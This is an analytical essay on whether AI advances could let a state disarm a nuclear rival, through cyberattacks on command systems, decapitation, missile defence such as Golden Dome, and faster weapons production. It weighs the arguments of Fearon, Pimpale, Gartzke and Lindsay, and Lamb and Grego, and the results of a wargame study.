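NC3 consists of many separate systems, of which the US Air Force alone owns more than 100, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). An attacker could disrupt warning, decision-making or communication without damaging the weapons themselves. Blinding the warning system prevents launch on warning, which matters most to a country whose silos would not survive an attack. Cutting leaders off from their advisers can prevent a decision. Blocking the final link to launch crews keeps them from receiving an order that their leaders have already given.

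Such attacks can disable a system, delay it or make people doubt it. A disabled system stays out of action until the victim rebuilds something, such as a bombed command centre, while a delay ends when technicians repair a link or switch to another. Doubt leaves the equipment working, but a leader may wonder whether a radar picture is real, or a crew whether an order is genuine. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article on how network design affects the danger, considers attacks on trust in data the most likely to cause escalation. Doubt is also unreliable for the attacker, because a leader who distrusts the data might either wait or fire.

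The political scientist James Fearon argues that most cyberattacks on NC3 would probably only delay retaliation (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). The loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The effects of sabotaging the weapons' own computers might last longer, though Fearon expects them to be temporary too. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Gartzke and Lindsay add that a blinded country would expect an attack and hurry to restore its ability to launch. Its repairs would make much of the attacker's intelligence out of date, so the attacker would probably get only one chance.

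Suppose technicians need three hours on average to restore a link, and are equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that the link is still down after t hours is then e^(−t/3), which is about 51 per cent after two hours and about 3 in 10,000 after a day. A Tomahawk takes roughly two hours to fly its full range, so such an outage could partly make up for the slowness of conventional missiles. But finding a fleet of missile submarines would take months even under Stefanick's generous assumptions, and no plausible communications failure would last that long.

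The United States combined the two kinds of attack against Iran on 28 February 2026. Foreign Policy's *Trump's New Cyber-First War Strategy* (2026) reports that American cyber and space operations began before the first bombs fell. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described their effects as "disrupting and degrading and blinding". Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the operations show how a military might open an attack on NC3, but not whether it would work.

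### Killing or isolating the leaders

An attacker could also try decapitation, by bombing the leaders and their command posts. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. No conventional bomb in Zhao's study could reach nearly that deep. Better intelligence would not help much, since the attacker may already know where the bunker is. AI could be more useful for tracking mobile command posts. Airborne ones are harder to follow because the Earth's curvature limits how far a ground radar can see.

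Governments have still taken the idea seriously. Gartzke and Lindsay describe an alleged Cold War American programme called CANOPY WING, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly involved jamming Soviet communications just before an attack, striking command bunkers with precision weapons, and using simulated voices to give false orders. The details are sketchy, and Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone seriously planned to disable Soviet NC3 without also striking the nuclear forces.

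The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to answer a successful decapitation, worked in three steps, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*:

1. After someone switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If it detected one, it checked whether there was still a working communications link to the leadership.
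3. If the link was dead, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

Perimeter is often described as fully automatic, but on this account a person still had to act at the end.

Perimeter was a serious obstacle to a nuclear decapitation strike, but it may be a weaker one to a wholly nonnuclear attack. The system as described would not have passed on the authority to launch without detecting a nuclear explosion. Britain's letters of last resort have a similar gap, since they too are meant for use after a nuclear strike. A state could close the gap by treating lost communications or a conventional attack as sufficient grounds for retaliation, but it would then be more likely to retaliate after an ordinary technical failure.

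### What AI has changed in cyber operations

The main change since 2025 is that AI can do work that used to require skilled hackers. In tests by the AI security firm Irregular, reported by the law and policy website Just Security, the leading models scored almost zero on expert-level attack challenges until mid-2025 but succeeded at 60 per cent of them by late autumn. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. Many had survived decades of expert review, according to the national security news site The Cipher Brief.

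These skills have also become easier for beginners to use. An earlier RAND study found no statistically significant benefit when people used AI for cyberattack tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 gave many more people such capabilities, including people without special expertise. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favour attackers in the near term.

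Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had large and lasting effects because attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, had to work within complicated systems of secrecy, and lacked enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to significantly expand the strategic potential of cyberattack, mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

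The difficulty of predicting effects is probably a greater obstacle to an attack on NC3 than that shortage. A major power could assign its best people to such an important target, but it would still need to know that the attack would work on the first attempt and at a chosen hour. AI may help by building better models of the target, but a model can only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of it.

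Skill against ordinary software also does not show that an AI system could get into isolated nuclear systems. An attacker can download open-source software and run it thousands of times to see what makes it fail, but normally has no copy of a rival's NC3 software and may not know which parts of the system use software at all. An intelligence service could perhaps steal the code, and AI might then find flaws in it quickly. But the defender always has the code and can use AI to search it first, so within NC3, AI may well help the defender more than the attacker.

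### Isolation, redundancy and the lack of a test

Fearon's basic answer to the threat is to isolate NC3 from other networks. He thinks nuclear systems must already be isolated to a significant degree, but that governments could do it more rigorously. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, judges that most nuclear powers have some ability to penetrate a rival's NC3, but that remote access is difficult in practice. Isolation is not a complete defence. Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached a plant with no internet connection. However, the operation took years to prepare, and it targeted industrial machines rather than a launch system with many backups.

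NC3 also has known weaknesses. In 1979 a task group of the US Strategic Air Command called its warning and communications systems "fragile". Gartzke and Lindsay recount that faulty computer parts caused false warnings of attack, as did a training tape once loaded by mistake. An official audit in 2015 still found gaps. The United States has since committed more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems, which are more capable but give cyberattackers more targets.

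States usually protect against such failures with redundancy. If an attacker can block each of five independent channels 90 per cent of the time, it can block all five only 59 per cent of the time. A flaw common to all the channels would greatly improve the attacker's odds, so Winter-Levy stresses that states use different frequencies and software. The network's layout matters too. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that a network built around a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them is harder to disable, but it is slower and more expensive.

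The attacker also cannot safely test its plan on a rival's real NC3 because, as Winter-Levy points out, trying out malicious software there could look like the start of a disarming strike. It would have to practise on a model, which would be incomplete because these networks are secret. It would probably also need to keep its access undetected for a long time. If the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a month, an intrusion has only a 48 per cent chance of lasting three years. A defender who discovered the intrusion might leave it in place for a while, and the attacker could then be relying on access that would fail when it was needed.

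These objections make it hard for an attacker to be confident that a cyberattack on NC3 would work, and an attacker would need that confidence more for a disarming strike that depended on the cyberattack than for almost any other military operation. The objections don't show that the cyberattack would fail, however. Outsiders know very little about the defences or the intrusions, and Long and Green describe a Cold War flaw that would reportedly have let Washington block Moscow's orders, which suggests that serious weaknesses can exist.

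### What codes can and cannot protect

As part of his reply, Fearon suggests that governments could make the necessary radio links impenetrable by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that sender and receiver both hold. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, so a new method, perhaps found by AI, could in principle break it.

The printed codes do not have this weakness. A submarine crew can collect them before leaving port. A forger has about one chance in 200 billion of guessing a single-use code of eight random letters, and no advance in mathematics improves those odds. The forger would have to steal the codes or recruit someone who had seen them.

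The larger weakness in Fearon's reply is that encryption protects an order from being read or forged, but not from being blocked. An attacker can limit retaliation by jamming the signal or disabling the transmitter, without understanding the order to fire. Redundant channels therefore matter more than cryptography against this threat.

### Why a secret advantage is dangerous

Unlike a state with missiles, a state that had compromised its rival's NC3 could not use the capability as a threat, because a rival that learned of the flaw could repair it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and software companies fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

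They argue that this could turn a crisis into a war. Nuclear weapons normally help rivals avoid fighting, because each side can show the other how much damage a war would do. If one side has secretly disabled the other's NC3, the two sides no longer agree about how much damage to expect. The attacker sees no need to back down. The victim would back down if it knew about the attack, but it also stands firm because it is still relying on a deterrent that may not work.

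In a simple example, the victim gains 10 if its rival backs down, loses 100 if there is a war, and gets nothing if it backs down itself. It believes the rival will back down 95 per cent of the time. Standing firm is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so it stands firm. But if the rival's secret advantage means it will back down only half the time, standing firm is worth −45. The victim chooses sensibly based on false information, which the rival cannot correct without giving up its advantage.

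The outcome changes if the victim detects an intrusion, or thinks it has. The table summarises Gartzke and Lindsay's analysis.

| What the victim finds | If its NC3 is compromised | If its NC3 is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High risk of war, because the two sides judge the balance differently | Deterrence works normally |
| A problem it cannot fix | It may give way, or fire while it thinks it still can | It may give way to a bluff, or fire because of a false alarm |
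| A problem it thinks it has fixed | The balance is restored, but distrust grows | Distrust grows for no good reason |

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the danger to be greatest between unequal rivals, such as the United States and North Korea, because the stronger state is more likely to break into its rival's command systems and the weaker state is less likely to detect the intrusion.

Gartzke and Lindsay overstate how open nuclear powers are. States display missiles at parades, but they hide their submarines and mobile launchers, so rivals may already disagree about how many weapons would survive. They also assume that revealing a cyber capability destroys it, though they accept that some intrusions may be too hard to remove during a crisis. AI could weaken this assumption further. A state that could find new flaws quickly might reveal one as a warning and keep others in reserve. The victim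 could use the same technology to find and repair those flaws, so it is unclear whether AI would make the commitment problem better or worse.

The argument also requires the attacker to trust an untested capability enough to risk nuclear war. Some experimental evidence bears on whether people would trust it that much.

### How players used an NC3 exploit in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the players were American, 16 per cent had nuclear expertise and 15 per cent had cyber expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country in dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear attack.

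The researchers randomly gave teams an "exploit" against the neighbour's NC3, a "vulnerability" in their own, both, or neither. They described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, stating that the cyberattack had a high probability of success and would prevent the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Attacked the rival's NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
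|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, combined with the row below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | See row above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Nine did in the second, and all nine had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference and about half the teams had it, the chance that all nine would have it is roughly one in 500. With only nine cases, however, the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to luck.

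The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or their command systems. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four did not use it. One team intended to disable the neighbour's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then force it to surrender. Players had worked out for themselves that a temporary cyberattack is most useful as part of a larger attack.

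Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence. That explanation is only partly convincing, because they had told players that the exploit would probably work, and they acknowledge that such an effective exploit is unlikely in reality. Better evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario, with no information about whether it would work. Expertise did not reliably prevent attacks either, since 58 per cent of teams with a nuclear expert attacked the rival's NC3, compared with 69 per cent of all teams. Pledges not to attack NC3 might therefore be hard to keep in a severe crisis.

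Teams that knew about a vulnerability in their own NC3 mostly became more cautious. Among players who had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several doubted that their weapons would work. No team wrote in its plan that fear of the vulnerability was a reason for using nuclear weapons, although some delegated or automated launch authority.

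This result fits Gartzke and Lindsay's suggestion that a victim who discovers its weakness may back down. The game did not test their most dangerous case, in which the victim is unaware of its weakness, because every vulnerable team had read about its weakness at the start. The game also had no live opponent, so no team faced a neighbour that detected the intrusion and responded. The results are therefore better evidence of how leaders might be tempted to use such a capability than of how the crisis would end.

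## Whether a large AI lead could overcome every countermeasure

Many of the obstacles to a disarming strike are matters of quantity. The attacker has too few sensors to follow every launcher, too few missiles to hit every silo, and too few interceptors to stop whatever survives. A state far ahead of its rival in AI might build enough of all three, and might answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, has published one of the more detailed versions of this argument. In full, it has four premises:

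- AI greatly reduces the cost and time of military engineering.
- The savings reverse the cost-exchange ratio, so that neutralising a nuclear weapon becomes cheaper than adding one.
- The rival cannot respond before the attacker is ready.
- The attacker's leaders trust the result enough to act on it.

The conclusion depends on all four, but Pimpale argues mainly for the first three. He is considering a nuclear first strike, but the same satellites and interceptors would also support a nonnuclear one.

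### What AI could save

Pimpale thinks deterrence has lasted because a disarming strike was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. Part of his evidence is an index of how exposed industries are to AI, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. But such an index only measures how much of an industry's work resembles what AI can do, not how much cheaper its products would become.

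His better evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Category | Share of spending | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis; also propellant, test facilities and hardware |
| Selling, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development |
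| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians, factory engineers, materials and components |

Pimpale regards the first category as mostly mental work and the second as almost entirely mental work. Even if AI did all the work in both for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three, because the third category would remain. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the cost of the third category by 68 to 80 per cent.

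Pimpale replies that components are expensive for the same reason rockets are. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers development and testing costs, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. Pimpale expects even larger savings on military products, because they require more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

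This works well for equipment made in small numbers, but the attacker in Pimpale's scenario buys in bulk. A $1 billion design effort adds $10 million to the price of each interceptor if the state buys 100, and $10,000 if it buys 100,000. In a large production run, most of the money goes on materials, machining and checking each unit. AI could still help by designing an interceptor that is easier to make, but robotics probably matters more than he allows. Cutting costs by a factor of two or three looks plausible on his figures. A tenfold cut would require AI to change manufacturing as well as engineering.

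### Missile defence after a first strike

Missile defence is central to the argument because even a very good first strike would probably miss some of the adversary's weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that missile defence "makes the whole scheme viable". He counts 44 American interceptors able to stop intercontinental missiles and gives each a 55 per cent chance of success.

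The table shows what those 44 interceptors could do against a full attack and against what strategists call a ragged retaliation, launched by a rival that has already lost most of its weapons. It assumes that interceptors fail independently of one another. Against the ragged retaliation, the defender fires four interceptors at each warhead.

| Incoming attack | Warheads stopped, on average | Warheads that arrive, on average |
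|---|---|---|
| 300 warheads | 24 | 276 |
| 10 warheads | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 warheads, each with nine convincing decoys | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The same interceptors stop 8 per cent of the warheads in the first case and 96 per cent in the second. A defence that does little against a full attack can therefore be valuable to a state that strikes first. Even in the second case, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead gets through. Decoys remove most of the benefit, because the defender has to spread its interceptors over a hundred objects.

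A ragged retaliation may also be large. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, estimate that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. Even an extraordinarily successful first strike that destroyed everything except that submarine would leave Russia with more than twice as many warheads as there are interceptors.

The 55 per cent figure may also be too high for a real attack. Lamb and Grego, both physicists, write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades without showing that any system could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. They do not expect the present interceptors to defend reliably against more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years.

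### The price of stopping a missile

Pimpale's second premise concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of an interceptor divided by the cost of the missile it stops. Glenn Kent's team used this ratio to argue against missile defence in the 1960s. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is ten and the defence loses the arms race. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 0.1, and buying more interceptors would make sense.

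The example assumes a hundredfold reduction, although Pimpale's article forecasts a tenfold one. It also assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. The table varies both assumptions and treats the decoys as almost free.

| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors fired per missile | Cost of stopping a $1 million missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million | 10 |
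| $1 million | 1 | $1 million | 1 |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| $100,000 | 4 | $400,000 | 0.4 |
| $100,000 | 40: four each for a warhead and nine decoys | $4 million | 4 |

A tenfold saving on interceptors only makes the two sides' costs equal. Even after a hundredfold saving, nine good decoys would put the defence back at a disadvantage. The result therefore depends at least as much on whether AI could tell warheads from decoys as on whether it could make interceptors cheap.

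A first strike improves the ratio of the attacker's costs to the rival's. Suppose the attacker uses one $1 million weapon against each missile and destroys nine in ten. The rival then has to buy ten more missiles, for $10 million, to add one survivor. The attacker needs ten more strike weapons, for $10 million, and one more interceptor, which also costs $10 million at the original price. The ratio therefore falls from ten to two, even without any savings from AI. This is the best economic argument for combining a strike with a defence. The rival's best reply is to add missiles that the strike is unlikely to reach, such as those on submarines, which cost more but would survive at a far higher rate.

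A rich state can also win a race in which each step costs it more than it costs its rival. The American economy is so much larger than Russia's that the United States could in principle outspend Russia even at a ratio of ten, but it could not do the same to China. Pimpale's second premise is therefore stronger than the ratio alone implies when the rival is much poorer, and it matters less whether AI makes the ratio fall below one.

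### What Golden Dome would cost

The United States is already trying to build a much larger defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system, soon named Golden Dome, to protect the country from missile attack by any adversary, including Russia and China. Its present aims are narrower. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the programme would prioritise defending against "coercive decapitation" and attacks by rogue states. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would use new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

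A defence built for small attacks is also suited to stopping a ragged retaliation after an American first strike, although neither priority has that purpose. Lamb and Grego list such retaliation among the smaller attacks that some experts want the United States to defend against.

The most disputed part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites carrying interceptors, an idea the United States considered in the 1980s under the name Brilliant Pebbles. The interceptors would ram missiles during the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight when the engines are burning. A missile is easy to see then and has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one hit could destroy them all.

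At any given moment, most of the interceptor satellites are over the wrong part of the world. An interceptor that flies at 6 kilometres a second and has 150 seconds to reach its target must start within 900 kilometres of it. Keeping one interceptor that close to every point on Earth takes at least 200 satellites. If the rival builds faster-burning missiles that halve the available time, the range also halves and the number of satellites quadruples, to about 800. Lair, Lewis and Stein therefore treat burn time as a key influence on cost in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). They estimate that a constellation would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat.

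The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimates in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system meeting the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon's figure is $185 billion over ten years, but CBO may have priced a different system, because the Pentagon keeps its design largely secret and refused CBO's requests for briefings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that CBO expected its version to be able to engage everything in an attack by North Korea, or in a small attack by Russia or China, but that a full-scale attack by Russia or China would overwhelm it.

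CBO's figures allow a more realistic calculation than Pimpale's example. The space layer in its estimate has 7,800 satellites and could engage ten missiles launched almost simultaneously. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) puts the price at $22 million per satellite, with nearly 1,600 replaced each year because satellites in such low orbits last only about five years. The layer therefore needs 780 satellites, costing about $17 billion, for each missile in the salvo. Over 20 years, the space layer costs about $74 billion per missile.

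If costs rose in proportion to the number of missiles, a tenfold saving would reduce the defender's cost per missile to $7.4 billion, and a hundredfold saving would reduce it to $740 million. A rival that could add a missile and keep it for 20 years for less than that would still spend less than the defender. These figures somewhat overstate the defender's costs, because the same satellites could engage more than ten missiles if the launches came from different regions or hours apart, as they might after a first strike. However, a surviving submarine could fire its missiles close together from one place.

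CBO's figures give more support to Pimpale's view that the attacker could afford the system. At CBO's price, his constellation of about 100,000 space-based interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion to build and $440 billion a year to replenish. A tenfold saving would reduce those costs to $220 billion and $44 billion a year, which the United States could afford. At CBO's ratio of interceptors to missiles, the constellation could engage roughly 130 missiles launched together. The rival could still add missiles more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors, but it might not be able to add enough of them.

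Cheaper launches alone wouldn't achieve this. Defense News (2025) reports that CBO's earlier estimates ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000. Launch accounted for only about two-fifths of each total, so most of the saving would have to come from the interceptors and the satellites that carry them. Guetlein has named AI among the technologies he hopes will reduce the cost of each interception.

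For now, the programme is far from that scale. Twelve companies have passed ground tests in a competition to build the space-based interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. Its funding is less certain. In *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, Lawrence (2026) reported in November that a Republican-led Senate committee had cut the administration's request and objected to the programme's reliance on a special budget procedure. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes a programme official the same week saying that work was continuing with the previous year's money.

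### Ways around a better defence

A rival has three kinds of answer to improved missile defence: decoys, missiles that manoeuvre, and nuclear weapons that do not arrive by missile.

AI might learn to tell real warheads from decoys by comparing data from many sensors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy pointed out that the AI would need reliable examples to learn from, which rivals have good reason to withhold. A state that knew others were watching its missile tests could also make its decoys behave misleadingly, so that the AI learned the wrong signs. Decoys released in space don't work against boost-phase interceptors, but faster-burning missiles do, and so does launching many missiles at once from a small area. Lair and colleagues call a space-based defence "expensive yet brittle" and judge that Russia and China could easily counter it very effectively.

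Manoeuvring weapons make it harder to predict where an interceptor should go. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, mentions hypersonic missiles and fractional orbital bombardment, in which a weapon enters orbit and can approach from an unexpected direction. He argues that large numbers of these weapons, mixed with decoys, would almost surely create a tracking problem that no computer could solve. "Almost surely" seems too strong, for the reasons that also weaken Geist's case on sensor fusion. A defence does not need a perfect solution to intercept most of the weapons, although intercepting most of those launched in retaliation for a first strike may not be enough.

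Fearon's third and most radical answer is that even if AI produced a perfect missile shield, a rival could still deliver nuclear weapons by undersea drone or smuggle small ones into the attacker's country in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon also relays a suggestion that, if submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not reach them.

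Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that a desperate state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory. The resulting climate collapse would harm everyone, and no missile defence could prevent it. They describe this and similar measures as extraordinarily dangerous.

These options show that even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect a state from nuclear weapons, but they are less convincing as a reason for calm. A hidden device could be stolen, go off by accident, or start a war if the other side found it. A state's threat to ruin its own climate is hard to believe until that state is close to collapse. Smaller nuclear powers would also need years to build a weapon like Poseidon. How much these options help therefore depends on whether the rival would have time to prepare them.

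### Months of lead and years of construction

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to turn it into a disarming capability. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start for at least the last 17 months of that period, and could use it to design countermeasures. A short lead is therefore not enough unless it grows.

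Pimpale thinks a large AI lead might overcome every countermeasure. Researchers move between companies and take what they know with them, which keeps the leading laboratories similar in capability. Governments could stop much of this spread of knowledge by treating AI research as a military secret. A state with better AI could also use it to improve its AI faster. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither guarantees a lead of several years, and Pimpale is unsure which country would have the lead.

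The length of the construction period matters just as much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Pimpale also applies to research, says that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts dominate. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

In a hypothetical ten-year weapons programme, design and analysis take six years, and building, testing and training take four. If AI made design and analysis ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years. Even if AI made them instantaneous, it would still take four. Golden Dome's timetable runs from an order in January 2025 to a second stage in 2035, which suggests that a large programme might take about ten years without AI acceleration.

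Fearon argues that the production and adoption of new weapons are hard to speed up. Even if AI finds a brilliant way to use drone swarms, someone still has to set up factories and production lines, and the armed forces then have to adopt the weapon. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who know different things and want different outcomes, and an AI cannot settle these by calculation alone. Although he is a sceptic, Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AI may be a much more efficient arms industry for whichever state reorganises best, which gives some support to Pimpale's first premise.

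### Windows before the rival adapts

Winter-Levy frames the problem as a race between two speeds: how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage, and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the attacker needs B years to build its capability, and the rival takes D years to notice and R more to adapt, the attacker has a window of

D + R − B

years, or none if the result is negative. The figures below are hypothetical.

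| Case | B, years to build | D, years to notice | R, years to adapt | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large satellite constellation | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | None |
| Secret advance in analysing existing intelligence | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| Very fast progress in AI and manufacturing | 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.25 years |

The second case follows Winter-Levy's distinction between visible and invisible advances. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or a sea full of sensors, but it might not notice that the United States had become much better at analysing data it already collects. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could hide some hardware too, for example by disguising an orbital weapon as a data centre in space. That might work for a few satellites, but hiding the purpose of 100,000 would be much harder.

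An advance the rival cannot see could reveal where launchers are, but the attacker would still have to hit them with its existing weapons and stop missiles fired by the survivors with its existing defences. The window would also be much shorter if the rival had adopted routine precautions before it knew of any breakthrough. Netting, decoys and faster driving do not require advanced AI, and crews could adopt some of them within weeks.

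*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived one at a time, which gave each side time to respond. If the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had nuclear submarines, the paper argues, both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike first. The author expects self-improving AI to advance military technology so quickly that the leading state gets years or even centuries ahead. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a state time, which it cannot use well unless it can develop or obtain advanced AI.

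The essay then argues that the United States would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to strengthen its forces. According to the essay, Russia is more exposed despite its larger arsenal, because it has almost no capacity to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed, since a defence would have fewer warheads to stop.

This ranking is more useful than a general forecast, though the judgement on Russia probably gives AI too much weight. Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available models some years behind the best, and those may be enough to design better decoys. Russia already has submarines and mobile launchers, and is developing Poseidon. It would have to maintain and adapt these forces, which is much easier than matching American AI. The premise that the rival cannot respond in time is most plausible for a state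 with few weapons, little AI and no submarines at sea, such as North Korea, and least plausible for China.

### Wonder weapons

Very fast progress might also produce a weapon that nobody has yet imagined. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, could create for national security. The first, as quoted by Kreps and colleagues, is the "sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons", which would give a large advantage to the first state to have them.

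Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Goldstein and Salib think this could be right but are not convinced. Nuclear weapons are an old technology, which may protect them, since the first ones contained no computers and the weapons are not networked. Better software also cannot make a submarine's engine noise carry farther through churning water.

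Fearon objects to the form of the argument. A debater who may give AGI any ability that physics allows can answer every defence by inventing another ability. If a country isolates its command network, the debater can say that the AI will blackmail the people who run it. If the country smuggles weapons past the missile shield, the AI will detect the smugglers. Fearon observes that if AI were that capable, nuclear deterrence might not be among a country's five worst problems. He concludes that wonder weapons are not likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack.

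The objection is fair, but it does not show that such a weapon is impossible. An AI might design Aschenbrenner's drones in a day, but making billions of them and getting them near their targets would take much longer and attract attention. A purely digital weapon has no production stage, so the wonder weapon that could appear most suddenly is a cyberattack. However, a cyberattack on command and communications would probably only delay retaliation. To surprise a rival and also disarm it, the weapon would have to combine the speed of software with lasting physical effects. Sabotaging the missiles' own electronics might do this, if the attacker could reach them.

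### Fixed limits on any AI

Some limits would apply to an AI of any ability. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon identify two kinds in *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper that Fearon cites. One comes from the laws of physics, and the other from computational complexity, which is how much calculation a problem requires.

If, for example, each additional vehicle doubles the number of possibilities that a computer has to check, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more vehicles. The defender could cancel out the improvement with 20 decoys. As with sensor fusion, however, the attacker can often find a shortcut that avoids checking every possibility.

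Fearon adds a limit on prediction that a defender can easily exploit. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, because it cannot get the information it would need. Randomly chosen patrols would therefore defeat an AI that had learned a submarine's habits, but not a sensor that could follow the submarine after it left port.

These limits make Pimpale's fourth premise harder to believe, because it requires leaders to be certain that AI has found every weapon. They don't affect the first premise, because nothing in complexity theory stops AI from making satellites cheaper.

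### Trusting an attack that nobody can test

Fearon's main argument is that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, software, missiles and the people who operate them. The attacker can attempt it only once and cannot rehearse it under real conditions. An air traffic system is also very complicated, but engineers learn from running it every day. Fearon therefore doesn't see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance that a first strike would succeed.

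A small error in estimating the reliability of each step would greatly change the estimated chance of success. Suppose 1,000 steps must all work. If each one works 99.99 per cent of the time, the operation succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, but if each works 99.9 per cent of the time, that falls to 37 per cent. To be reasonably sure that a step fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Militaries test few weapons anywhere near that many times.

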